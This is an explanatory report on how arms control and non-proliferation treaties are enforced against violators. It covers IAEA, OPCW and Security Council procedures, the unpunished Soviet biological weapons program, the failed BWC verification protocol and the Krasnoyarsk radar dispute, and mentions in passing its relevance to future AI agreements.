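# How international security agreements are enforced against violators, and what this means for agreements on AI

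## The penalties available and who can impose them

In arms control and non-proliferation treaties, states promise not to build, test, keep or use certain weapons. The main global ones are the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. There is no world government above the parties, so when one of them breaks its promise, the others have to decide whether and how to respond. Members of proposed agreements to limit AI development would be in the same position.

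The best-known statement of the problem is "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article by Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Debate over a nuclear test ban was then mostly about how to catch secret tests. Iklé answered that "detecting violations is not enough", because a government tempted to cheat also considers whether it can discourage, get around or absorb the reaction. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, had already argued that the risk of detection does not deter anyone who expects to come out ahead afterwards.

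Verification is the gathering of evidence on whether a party keeps a treaty, through inspections, declarations, sensors and satellites. Enforcement is what other states or a treaty body do to a violator after finding a breach, to end it, limit its effects or deter others. Some lawyers define enforcement more broadly. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, includes even legal and technical help to willing states, as the soft end of enforcement. The narrower definition suits the hard cases, where the violator does not want help.

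Iklé expected little from penalties that only restore the military balance as it stood before the treaty. The cheat's view of such penalties, in a phrase of Iklé's that Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes, is "heads you lose, tails we're even". Some simple arithmetic, which is not Iklé's own, shows why. Let G be the violator's gain if nobody stops it, p the chance that others detect the breach, q the chance that they react once they have detected it, and P the loss that the reaction inflicts, compared with never having cheated. On average, cheating pays whenever

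(1 − pq) × G > pq × P.

If the other parties only restore the old balance, the penalty P is zero, and cheating is worthwhile unless detection and reaction are both certain. Better inspections cannot make up for governments that will not act. Even with excellent inspections (p = 0.9), if the chance of a reaction is only three in ten (q = 0.3), the penalty must be 2.7 times the gain to deter cheating. If q is also 0.9, a penalty of about a quarter of the gain is enough.

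Governments also have reasons not to act. Iklé thought an injured state might care more about protecting its long-term policies than about responding to a single breach that had already happened, and that people around the world forget violations quickly. States that impose penalties beyond restoring the balance must also pay for more arms and risk a faster arms race.

### From consultation to force

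The mildest response is to ask for an explanation. Any party can do this, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) both oblige their members to consult. The CWC also lets the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, tell a state to correct a problem by a set date. According to the CWC's *Article VIII*, the Council's decisions on matters of substance need the votes of two thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

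The next step is a non-compliance finding, a formal decision by a treaty body that a state has broken its obligations. For nuclear material, the 35-member Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, makes that decision. Under the IAEA Statute, a finding needs only a simple majority of those present and voting, and the quorum is two thirds of the Board, so thirteen votes can be enough if few members attend. Findings are still rare. VCDNP (2022), a research center in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance with safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting for and inspecting nuclear material.

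A treaty body can then withdraw benefits or suspend rights. The IAEA Board can cut off nuclear assistance, including assistance from another member state, and call for the return of equipment. Suspending a member's rights and privileges is harder because the Board must recommend it and two thirds of those voting in the General Conference must agree. The Statute also allows this only for a state that has "persistently violated" its undertakings. Under the CWC, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, can suspend a state's rights on the Council's recommendation if two thirds of those voting agree, but the state keeps all its obligations.

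Referral means reporting the violation to the UN Security Council, the only body that can order measures binding on every UN member. The IAEA Board refers a case by the same simple majority. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to have its resolutions on Iran sent to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger were opposed. Under the BWC, any single party may lodge a complaint with the Council without a prior vote. The BWC has the weakest institutions but the lowest bar for referral, though a complaint from one government carries less weight than one backed by an inspectorate's findings.

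A single state can impose sanctions quickly because it needs no international vote. It can freeze assets, ban trade or open prosecutions under its own law, and regional bodies can do much the same. *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (Trapp and Tang, 2021) lists economic sanctions, targeted sanctions and court proceedings among the measures states can take outside the Chemical Weapons Convention's own mechanisms. However, other countries can still trade with the violator. UN sanctions legally bind all member states, but they require the Security Council's agreement.

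An injured party may also stop meeting its own obligations. It decides this alone, within the limits that the law of treaties sets for a serious ("material") breach. It can suspend particular obligations or leave the treaty, as the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia in 2019. General international law also allows countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts taken in response to another state's unlawful act. Dunworth cites a 1978 arbitration that upheld a US ban on French flights as a response to France's breach of an air services agreement. It is less certain that this rule applies to weapons treaties, since countermeasures may not override humanitarian prohibitions on reprisals. Responding in kind may also be impractical. As Roberts pointed out, the United States was never going to answer a Russian breach of the BWC by rebuilding the biological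 arsenal it gave up in 1969. The threat works when the injured party still wants the weapon, as it may with missiles, but has little force when that party gave the weapon up because it had no use for it.

As a last resort, the Security Council can authorize force, by the same vote as sanctions. A state that acts without the Council has to rely on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs" and requires an immediate report to the Council. Breaking a treaty is not in itself an armed attack, so the legal case for striking a suspected weapons program without the Council's approval is weak.

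### How the Security Council acts

The Council's coercive powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council must first determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, and then choose its measures. Under Article 41 it can require members to take measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications with a state, wholly or in part, or breaking off diplomatic relations. Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land if the Council considers that measures under Article 41 "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it need not try sanctions first. Member states carry out these decisions under Article 48, because the Council has no forces or customs officers of its own.

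Each substantive Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The United Nations' *Voting System* page records that all five have used this veto. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, and the resolution passes if nine other members support it. Seven members can also block a resolution without a veto by not voting for it.

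Under Article 27, the voting rule, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes under Chapter VII. A permanent member accused of breaking a treaty can therefore veto sanctions against itself. It can also veto sanctions against an ally. The veto also protects sanctions already in place, since ending open-ended sanctions requires a resolution too. The "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relies on this.

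After a vote, a separate committee of all fifteen Council members is responsible for each set of sanctions. These committees oversee asset freezes, travel bans and arms embargoes, consider requests for exemptions and read reports from expert panels, small groups of investigators who look for evasion. According to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026), the panel on Libya found continuous breaches of the arms embargo in its latest report, and named Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye among the states responsible. The Council had created the panel fifteen years earlier. The panel can name offenders, but governments must make another decision to penalize them.

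The panels and committees that oversee sanctions are easier to stall than the sanctions themselves, so a permanent member that loses the vote on a penalty can still weaken its enforcement. Many panels, and some whole sanctions regimes, run for a fixed term and lapse unless the Council renews them. Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* carries notices of upcoming renewal votes on Libya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The committees also need chairs, who usually come from the ten elected members, but the permanent five must agree to their appointment. By August 2026 the Council had gone almost eight months without agreeing on chairs, the longest such delay in its history, and its rotating monthly presidents were handling urgent business in the meantime. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, traced the impasse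 mainly to a quarrel over the Iran committee, and quoted an analyst at the International Crisis Group who saw it as Russian retaliation, with implicit Chinese support, for the return of UN sanctions on Iran.

### What the treaty bodies can do alone

The table shows which penalties each regime can impose without the Security Council. It draws on the IAEA Statute, Articles VIII and XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention and, for the Biological Weapons Convention, Nonproliferation eLearning's *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*.

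| | NPT and IAEA | CWC | BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing body | IAEA, with inspectors and a 35-member Board | OPCW, with inspectors and a 41-member Council | None; a support unit of five staff |
| Non-compliance finding | Board, simple majority | Text names no body; Council or Conference can act by two thirds | No body has this power |
| What it can withhold | Nuclear assistance (Board); membership rights (General Conference, two thirds) | Rights and privileges (Conference, two thirds), but never membership | Nothing |
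| Referral to the Security Council | Board must report what it finds | Conference or Council, in cases of "particular gravity" | Any party may complain |

On paper, the nuclear system comes closest to being automatic. Inspectors "shall" report non-compliance to the Director General, who "shall" pass the report to the Board, which "shall" report any breach it finds to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls this sequence clear and straightforward, but only in theory. The Board has to refer a case only once it has found a breach, and the Statute sets no deadline for that vote. A majority that would rather negotiate can therefore delay both the finding and the referral.

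The IAEA's own penalties are also narrow. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat observe in *IAEA Safeguards Sanctions* that these penalties are confined to nuclear matters. The agency can suspend, end or withdraw nuclear assistance. That would hurt a state that depends on foreign reactor fuel, but a state that has built its weapons program at home, or bought it through smugglers, has much less to lose.

The CWC goes somewhat further, because its Conference can recommend "collective measures" to all parties when a prohibited activity may seriously damage the treaty's purpose. Each government still decides whether to follow the recommendation. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, the Council has generally sought consensus in practice, which makes it easier for a violator's allies to block action than the two-thirds rule suggests. The BWC has no inspectors, council or penalties of its own.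 Its support unit handles administration under a mandate that the parties must keep renewing and that currently runs to 2027.

In all three regimes, governments, not inspectors or other technical staff, decide whether a state is in breach and choose the penalty, and they weigh the evidence alongside trade, alliances and their other disputes.

### Judging whether a penalty worked

A penalty can succeed by one standard and fail by another, so it helps to keep five of them apart.

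Speed is the easiest to measure, as the time from the first public evidence of a breach to the first real penalty. Intelligence services often know earlier, but other states can hardly join a penalty on evidence they have not seen. Even public evidence may not convince them. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons ("yellow rain") in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many US allies did not believe it. Roberts thought that the episode damaged American credibility in later cases, and that governments may find arguing over evidence more convenient than acting on it.

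The second result is harm to the violator, through lost trade, frozen money, isolation or military damage. The third is a change in conduct, in which the state stops the forbidden activity, declares what it did and lets inspectors confirm it. Penalties often harm a state without changing its conduct, and observers can disagree about their effect even in the same case. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in the decisions Pyongyang made at the time. Dunworth notes that other commentators consider sanctions counterproductive, and points to North Korea, Iraq and Iran as apparent examples. As of 2001, Roberts could find few cases of restored compliance that did not depend on a change of regime.

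Enforcement can also limit a violator's capability, even if its aims don't change. Inspectors can destroy the centrifuges, precursor chemicals or missile parts it needs, or an embargo can keep them out. These limits can matter more to neighboring states than an apology, but they last only as long as the inspections or embargo do, unless the violator also gives up its aims.

The fifth standard, deterrence of other states, may be the most important, and it is by far the hardest to observe. A country that never wanted nerve gas and a country that wanted it but feared the penalty look the same from outside, and the second has no reason to identify itself. The visible cases are mostly states that existing threats failed to stop, so they make deterrence look weaker than it is. Nor can anyone observe what would have happened without the penalty. The remaining evidence is indirect. It includes what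 officials later said about their calculations, whether other states slowed or sped up their own programs after a violation was penalized or went unpunished, and how many later left the treaty. Roberts most feared the lesson other states would draw from failure. If Iraq and North Korea both kept their weapons programs despite opposition from the great powers, others would conclude that arms control was powerless.

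### Management or penalties

Scholars disagree about how much treaties need such penalties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states generally mean to keep the treaties they sign, because they negotiated them to suit their interests and because reneging damages their standing. They attributed most breaches to problems other than deliberate cheating: the text is ambiguous and two governments read it differently, a state lacks the money, laws or trained officials to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed. They recommended managing compliance through reporting, consultation, help and persistent pressure on states to explain themselves. They considered formal sanctions hard to agree on, costly to use and usually ineffective.

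George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states mostly comply and that penalties are rare, but suggested that states may comply because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a party gains by cheating while the others comply, and the larger the penalty needed to deter it. In the inequality above, depth raises G, so P has to rise too. A good record of compliance with shallow treaties is therefore little evidence of whether states would comply with a deep one without penalties.

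Both accounts fit part of the weapons record. Dunworth observes that the vast majority of parties to these treaties have never had the weapons and pose no security risk to the regime. If one of these states lacks an export law, it has a drafting problem, and sanctions would be absurd. Roberts, looking at the few dangerous cases, concluded that some states sign with the intent to cheat. Unlike a pollution treaty, which can survive a handful of cheats, a weapons ban may lose most of its benefit because of one secret arsenal. A theory that explains nearly all breaches may therefore still fail to explain the most important ones.

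The enforcement school has its own problem, which is finding states willing to punish violators. In a treaty between two rivals, the injured party has a strong reason to respond, but when a treaty has nearly two hundred members, most are in no danger from any given breach. Roberts noted that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's. Few members of a deep treaty may be willing to bear the burden of imposing the penalties it needs.

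The two schools also disagree about how to respond first to a violation, with the management school favoring patience and help and the enforcement school favoring a quick, certain penalty. Governments have to choose early, often before the facts are clear, and a state that is cheating on purpose has good reason to claim that it is confused or short of funds.

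## The Soviet biological weapons program, a breach without a penalty

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and violated it from the day it took effect in March 1975. Tens of thousands of people worked in the secret Soviet weapons program. No government or international body penalized Moscow, even though the United States and Britain suspected the program in the 1970s and had a detailed account of it from 1989, and Russia's president admitted to it in 1992.

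### Consultation, then a complaint the accused can block

Article V of the BWC requires the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem with how the treaty is applied. Two governments can do this privately, and since 1991 any party has been able to request a formal meeting of all parties, but neither process produces a ruling. Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council and should supply its evidence. All parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens, but the Council does not have to open one, and the treaty specifies no measures to follow an investigation.

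A permanent member of the Security Council accused under Article VI can veto both an investigation and a penalty. A proposal that the five permanent members give up their veto over investigations failed during the treaty's drafting. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain, and this rule would normally apply to the vote on whether to investigate, but Council members have hardly ever observed it since 1960. During the Cold War, a complaint against Moscow could have produced an embarrassing public debate and probably nothing more.

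The treaty also gave no one the right to carry out inspections. Britain's original draft had provided for on-site verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement submitted to the US House of Representatives. American officials believed that Moscow would never accept inspections. Their chief negotiator, James Leonard, called the result a "gentleman's agreement" (Cross and Klotz, *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*).

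### Weapons work under civilian cover

The Soviet program began in 1928. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before Moscow signed the BWC. *Russia Biological Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, instead dates the secret decree authorizing the expansion to 1973. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, by Leitenberg's co-author on the history, Zilinskas (2016), gives much of the credit for the expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist who wanted money for genetic engineering and saw that the state would pay for weapons sooner than for medicines.

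Soviet officials also doubted that the United States had given up biological weapons, as it said it would in 1969. When four of them toured former US weapons laboratories in August 1972, their leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American program continued. The FBI and the US Army encouraged this belief after November 1969 by using a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States had a covert program. They stopped in mid-1971. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

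Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that also did genuine pharmaceutical research. By 1990 it had about 38 facilities, some of which had no part in the weapons program. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defense, agriculture and health, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were standby plants, which together could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to prepare for war.

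Estimates of the program's staff depend on who is counted. NTI estimates that the program employed about 65,000 people at its height, at a cost of 100 to 200 million rubles a year. Its figures for the main parts are 30,000 to 40,000 people in Biopreparat, about 15,000 in military institutes and about 10,000 scientists under the agriculture ministry. Only about 9,000 of Biopreparat's staff were key scientists and engineers, and far fewer knew what the work was for. At the Vector virology institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance for offensive work.

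### From Sverdlovsk to the Trilateral Statement

In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 77 people fell ill, and between 66 and 68 died. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western analysts suspected an accident with weapons material, and the Carter and Reagan administrations raised the matter with Moscow six or seven times. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were harming the BWC and destroying détente. Soviet officials were still presenting the meat story in Geneva and the United States between 1986 and 1988.

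Washington could not prove otherwise. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the Leitenberg and Zilinskas book, quotes the book as calling American intelligence about the program in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". That intelligence was only a little better in the 1980s. The cause of the outbreak remained disputed until 1992, when Russia admitted a team of Western scientists led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. They studied the data, interviewed survivors and traced the outbreak to the military plant.

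In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. (Leitenberg dates the defection to October, Zilinskas to March.) Pasechnik's debriefings showed the British and Americans that they had badly underestimated the program. They protested to Moscow jointly and in private in 1990, on 14 May according to Cross and Klotz and in mid-March according to Leitenberg.

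Between May 1990 and July 1991, President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, their foreign ministers and other senior officials pressed the Soviet leadership on as many as fifteen occasions to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed. Politburo papers that came to light in 2006 show that he knew about it, though Soviet officers also habitually lied to the Politburo about the program.

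Starting in 1991, each side let the other visit some suspected facilities, but the visits did not settle the dispute. Soviet hosts denied any violation at their own sites. Because the visits were reciprocal, Soviet officials also toured American sites, and they used those tours to accuse the United States of continuing offensive work.

The denials ended after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Boris Yeltsin, under American pressure, publicly admitted in 1992 that there had been an offensive program. In April he banned the work by decree. He also promised to dismiss the officers who ran it, but never did. After further defections, Washington and London said that the program was still running. In September they obtained the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to open its military biological facilities to visits. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, defected to the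 United States soon afterwards and also reported that Russia was continuing parts of the program.

Over the next few years, Russian negotiators kept the military facilities closed by insisting on settling definitions and rules for the visits first and by demanding access to American military medical laboratories overseas. President Bill Clinton appealed to Yeltsin repeatedly without result, and the talks stopped in 1996. Three Defense Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

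### Why London and Washington kept it quiet

An Article VI complaint would have meant giving the Security Council, and in effect every party to the treaty, intelligence that rested heavily on one defector. Cross and Klotz think this is probably why the two governments worked outside the treaty altogether.

The US government publicly accused Moscow of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, first in its 1990 compliance report to Congress and again at the treaty's 1991 review conference. But it withheld the details, which might have persuaded other countries, and imposed no penalty. It was much firmer about another Soviet breach, an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts that Washington told Moscow no future agreement on strategic arms would be possible until the radar was dealt with. The two sides signed the START treaty on strategic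 nuclear weapons in July 1991, while the biological program was still running.

The other reason was that British and American leaders wanted the arms reductions Gorbachev was offering and feared weakening him, because his likeliest replacements were worse. During these same months he was negotiating over German reunification while the Warsaw Pact fell apart, the Baltic republics demanded independence and Soviet cities ran short of food. The attempted coup of August 1991 showed that their fear was reasonable. A public confrontation might have wrecked agreements that did far more for Western security than closing the laboratories would have.

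But Soviet leaders also learned they could dismiss as many as fifteen high-level appeals without penalty. The case for patience was weaker after 1992. By then Russia had admitted the breach and signed a specific promise to open its military sites, so accusing it of breaking that promise would have revealed few secrets. The West still did not want to weaken Yeltsin, and it let the promise lapse.

### What shrank the program

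The Politburo began discussing the program, under the label "Special Problems", in November 1986, three years before Pasechnik defected. Diplomats were then negotiating the ban on chemical weapons, and Soviet leaders expected it to bring foreign inspectors into their plants. They planned to destroy the biological stockpile and keep everything else. After repeated delays, the destruction apparently began only in late 1989. The prospect of inspections under the chemical weapons ban may therefore have done more to remove the stocks than any protest under the BWC.

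Defectors did the most to expose the rest of the program. The joint protest of 1990 followed Pasechnik's debriefing, and the Trilateral Statement followed further defections. But exposure alone did not close the program, since Gorbachev kept denying it for more than a year.

The Soviet collapse brought to power a government willing to admit the facts. It also left parts of the program outside Russia, including the Aral Sea test site and a large anthrax production plant at Stepnogorsk, in newly independent Kazakhstan. This fits Roberts's observation that compliance has seldom returned without a change of regime, although the new regime restored it only in part. According to NTI, many of the officers who had run the Soviet program took charge of Russia's biological defense work and of the commission meant to oversee disarmament.

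American and European programs achieved what diplomacy had not by paying to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian research and business. Foreign officials gained access to the sites and assurance that the new work was legitimate, and scientists had a reason to stay. Leitenberg found that virtually no proliferation from the program appears to have taken place. About ten or twelve identified specialists went to Iran, none of them from Biopreparat's four main institutes. NTI is less reassured, noting that Russia never consolidated its scattered collections of dangerous pathogens and that most Western aid went to reducing nuclear risks.

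Paying violators to stop could encourage governments to start forbidden programs in the hope of being paid to end them. In this case, the money went mainly to laboratories and scientists whose state had collapsed, not to the leaders who had ordered the breach. The payments worked because the recipients needed the money and could use their skills for other work. The military laboratories stayed under officers with an interest in the old program, and aid never opened them to outsiders.

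Britain and the United States also handled South Africa's biological program outside the treaty. Cross and Klotz date the start of that program, Project Coast, to 1981 and its effective end to 1993, before the two governments applied pressure. South Africa let their officials interview the main figures and visit the sites, and Nelson Mandela's government later declared the program in documents submitted under the BWC. South Africa had already stopped its program when it gave full answers through quiet diplomacy, whereas Russia, where powerful officers wanted to continue, signed a statement but denied access to sites.

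### Would inspections have been enough?

People often blame the Soviet breach on the lack of inspectors, and for the years from 1979 to 1989 they have a good case. If Meselson's team could establish the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak thirteen years later, inspectors with a right of entry could probably have done it within months. Moscow would have had to let them in or openly refuse. The Politburo discussions of 1986 also suggest that expecting visitors can change what a government is willing to store.

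The argument is much weaker for the years after 1989. The British and American governments knew about the program, Gorbachev knew that they knew, and the program continued. By the calculation in the first section, even certain detection does not deter a state that expects no penalty. An inspectorate's report would still have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Inspectors would have helped with one of the two reasons for secrecy, the need to protect defectors who supplied evidence. Any government can read and cite an international inspection report, so inspections might have brought more countries into the argument. But Western leaders would have been no more willing to endanger Gorbachev.

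Biology is also hard to inspect. Much of the equipment and many of the organisms have legitimate uses, and a standby weapons plant with empty tanks can look much like a vaccine factory. The 1991 visits reached real weapons facilities and ended in an exchange of accusations. American negotiators also thought Moscow would not have signed a treaty with inspections in 1972. If they were right, the alternative to a weak BWC was a treaty without the country that had the largest program.

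### The protocol that failed

From 1995 to 2001, a group of BWC parties tried to add the verification measures the treaty lacked. Their draft protocol would have required annual declarations of biological defense facilities, visits to randomly selected sites and investigations of alleged breaches, and created an organization to run them.

The draft protocol also contained penalties, which the drafters took mostly from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the October 1999 text, a conference of the parties could restrict or suspend the rights of a state that failed to correct a problem by a set date. The conference could also recommend measures to all members and refer the matter to the United Nations. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention later used the same power of suspension against Syria.

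In *Article V*, a commentary on this clause of the draft, Sims (1999) expected little from the clause. The drafters had taken its title from the chemical treaty but dropped the words "including sanctions". They were still arguing over whether to call recommended measures "collective" or "joint", because some governments associated "collective" with Security Council sanctions. The draft ruled out expulsion and made no penalty automatic. Sims thought automatic penalties were unrealistic, since states struggle to agree on measures even after a breach. Against a country with a Security Council veto, such as Russia, the heaviest sanction in the protocol would have been the loss of its rights in the new organization.

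The protocol was never adopted. The George W. Bush administration withdrew from the negotiations in 2001 and, according to Cross and Klotz, threatened countries that supported the protocol to get them to abandon it. The Obama administration did not revive it.

### Article VI used at last

No state invoked Article VI during the Soviet violation. Russia was the first to do so, in 2022, with a complaint against the United States and Ukraine.

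Shortly after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia alleged that American-funded laboratories there were doing military biological work. It sent questions to the American and Ukrainian governments in June, then called a meeting under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, which 89 parties attended in September. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) records that they reached no consensus on whether the allegations had merit. On 24 October Russia lodged a complaint with the Security Council and attached a draft resolution. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) describes the draft, which called for a commission to investigate and report by 30 November.

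The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted in favor, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The resolution fell seven votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without the Western vetoes. In the speeches recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022), five of the ten abstaining members (Mexico, Ireland, Albania, Norway and Brazil) said that Russia had not met the conditions for an investigation or had produced no credible evidence. Norway also objected that Russia had written the resolution on its own complaint. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how to use Article VI before the Council set a precedent.

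The Council handled a weak complaint sensibly and without needing a veto, but how it would treat a strong complaint against a permanent member is untested. In June 2026 Russia's defense ministry was still pressing its claims about Ukrainian biolabs, saying that newly declassified American documents supported them (Xinhua, *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs*, 2026).

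The United States still publishes its own judgments of Russia, as it did of the Soviet Union. The State Department (2025) compliance report, issued that April, again has a section on Russia and the BWC, alongside sections on China, North Korea and Iran. These reports give one government's opinion and do not bind other governments.

In October 2026 an employee of a Russian plague research institute in Siberia died, and Russian officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). The State Department sent Moscow an official request for information, Knox (2026) reported in *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026) said Washington had warned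 that withholding the details ran counter to Russia's international health obligations. That complaint concerns disease reporting and does not accuse Russia of weapons work. But as in the first inquiries about Sverdlovsk, the United States had to ask Moscow for the facts and had no inspectorate to send.

### The working group in 2026

The parties returned to verification in December 2022, when their review conference created a working group on strengthening the treaty, with compliance and verification as one of its seven subjects. The group decides by consensus, so the countries most likely to be inspected can block any proposal for inspections. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. At the August 2026 session, the United States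 questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

By the end of that session the delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report and settled nearly all the disputed language on compliance. The figure overstates what they achieved, because the compliance language only lists topics that future discussions of verification might cover. The draft would also create two new bodies to deal with scientific advice and international cooperation, but neither would judge or penalize a violator. The agreement on individual passages also lapses if the whole report fails.

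Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding", as quoted in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office, UNODA. The group's report then goes to a review conference in 2027.

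## Breaches of treaties between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have limited their nuclear forces mainly through treaties with each other. No council or court could find either party in breach or order a remedy. Each treaty had a joint commission, where the two governments discussed complaints but could settle them only if both agreed. Sur (1994), in *Disarmament and Arms Limitation Obligations*, observed that a state that has to judge a breach alone tends to respond alone, in defense of its own interests. Its most obvious response is to stop complying too.

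### What the injured party may do

The main legal rule is Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a "material breach", the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Because the test is the importance of the provision, a missile that flies slightly farther than the treaty allows may be a material breach when a late report is not.

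Termination ends both sides' obligations permanently, while suspension lifts them temporarily and bars both sides from obstructing the treaty's resumption. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that wants to suspend or terminate a treaty must give notice, normally three months ahead. If the other side objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. The last resort is a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding. The United States never ratified the convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

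When an injured state takes a countermeasure, it withholds something it still owes, but the whole treaty stays in force. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN's body of legal experts, set out the conditions. The state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. The measure should be reversible as far as possible, and it must end once the other side complies, because its purpose is "inducement, not punishment". It must also be proportionate. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* defines this as commensurate with the injury, considering the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. If the state is wrong that the other side broke the treaty, its countermeasure may itself be a breach.

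Arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw without proving a material breach. The party must decide that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and then give notice. The notice period was six months in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and three in New START. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the NPT. A government can also build more of the weapons it is allowed to have, or refuse to sign new agreements, without breaking any promise.

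### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide defenses against long-range missiles. Either side could have stockpiled interceptors in secret, but the huge radars needed to track incoming warheads took five to seven years to build and were impossible to hide. The treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they would be of little use in directing a defense of the interior.

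In July 1983 American intelligence found an early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border and facing northeast. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) recounts the six-year dispute that followed. Former Soviet officials have said that they first chose a lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, but that building on permafrost there would have been slow and expensive. They knew the Krasnoyarsk site broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and expected Washington to treat it as a technicality.

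Moscow said that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and that nobody could judge it before it was switched on. The design did not suit that purpose, since the radar's face pointed at the horizon and could not scan directly overhead. Even critics of the Reagan administration rejected Moscow's explanation, though some doubted that the radar mattered much. Members of Congress who visited in 1987 thought the radar was meant for early warning and was poorly suited to directing interceptors.

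The Soviet government countered that the United States was itself violating the ABM Treaty by building new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, neither of which is on the edge of American territory. Washington answered that it was only modernizing older radars at both sites, which the treaty exempted. From 1985 Soviet negotiators offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans stopped at the other two sites. Later they offered to remove the radar's equipment in return for an American promise not to leave the treaty, which would have constrained Reagan's missile defense program. In September 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international space center. The Americans refused every offer and insisted that only the foundations could stay.

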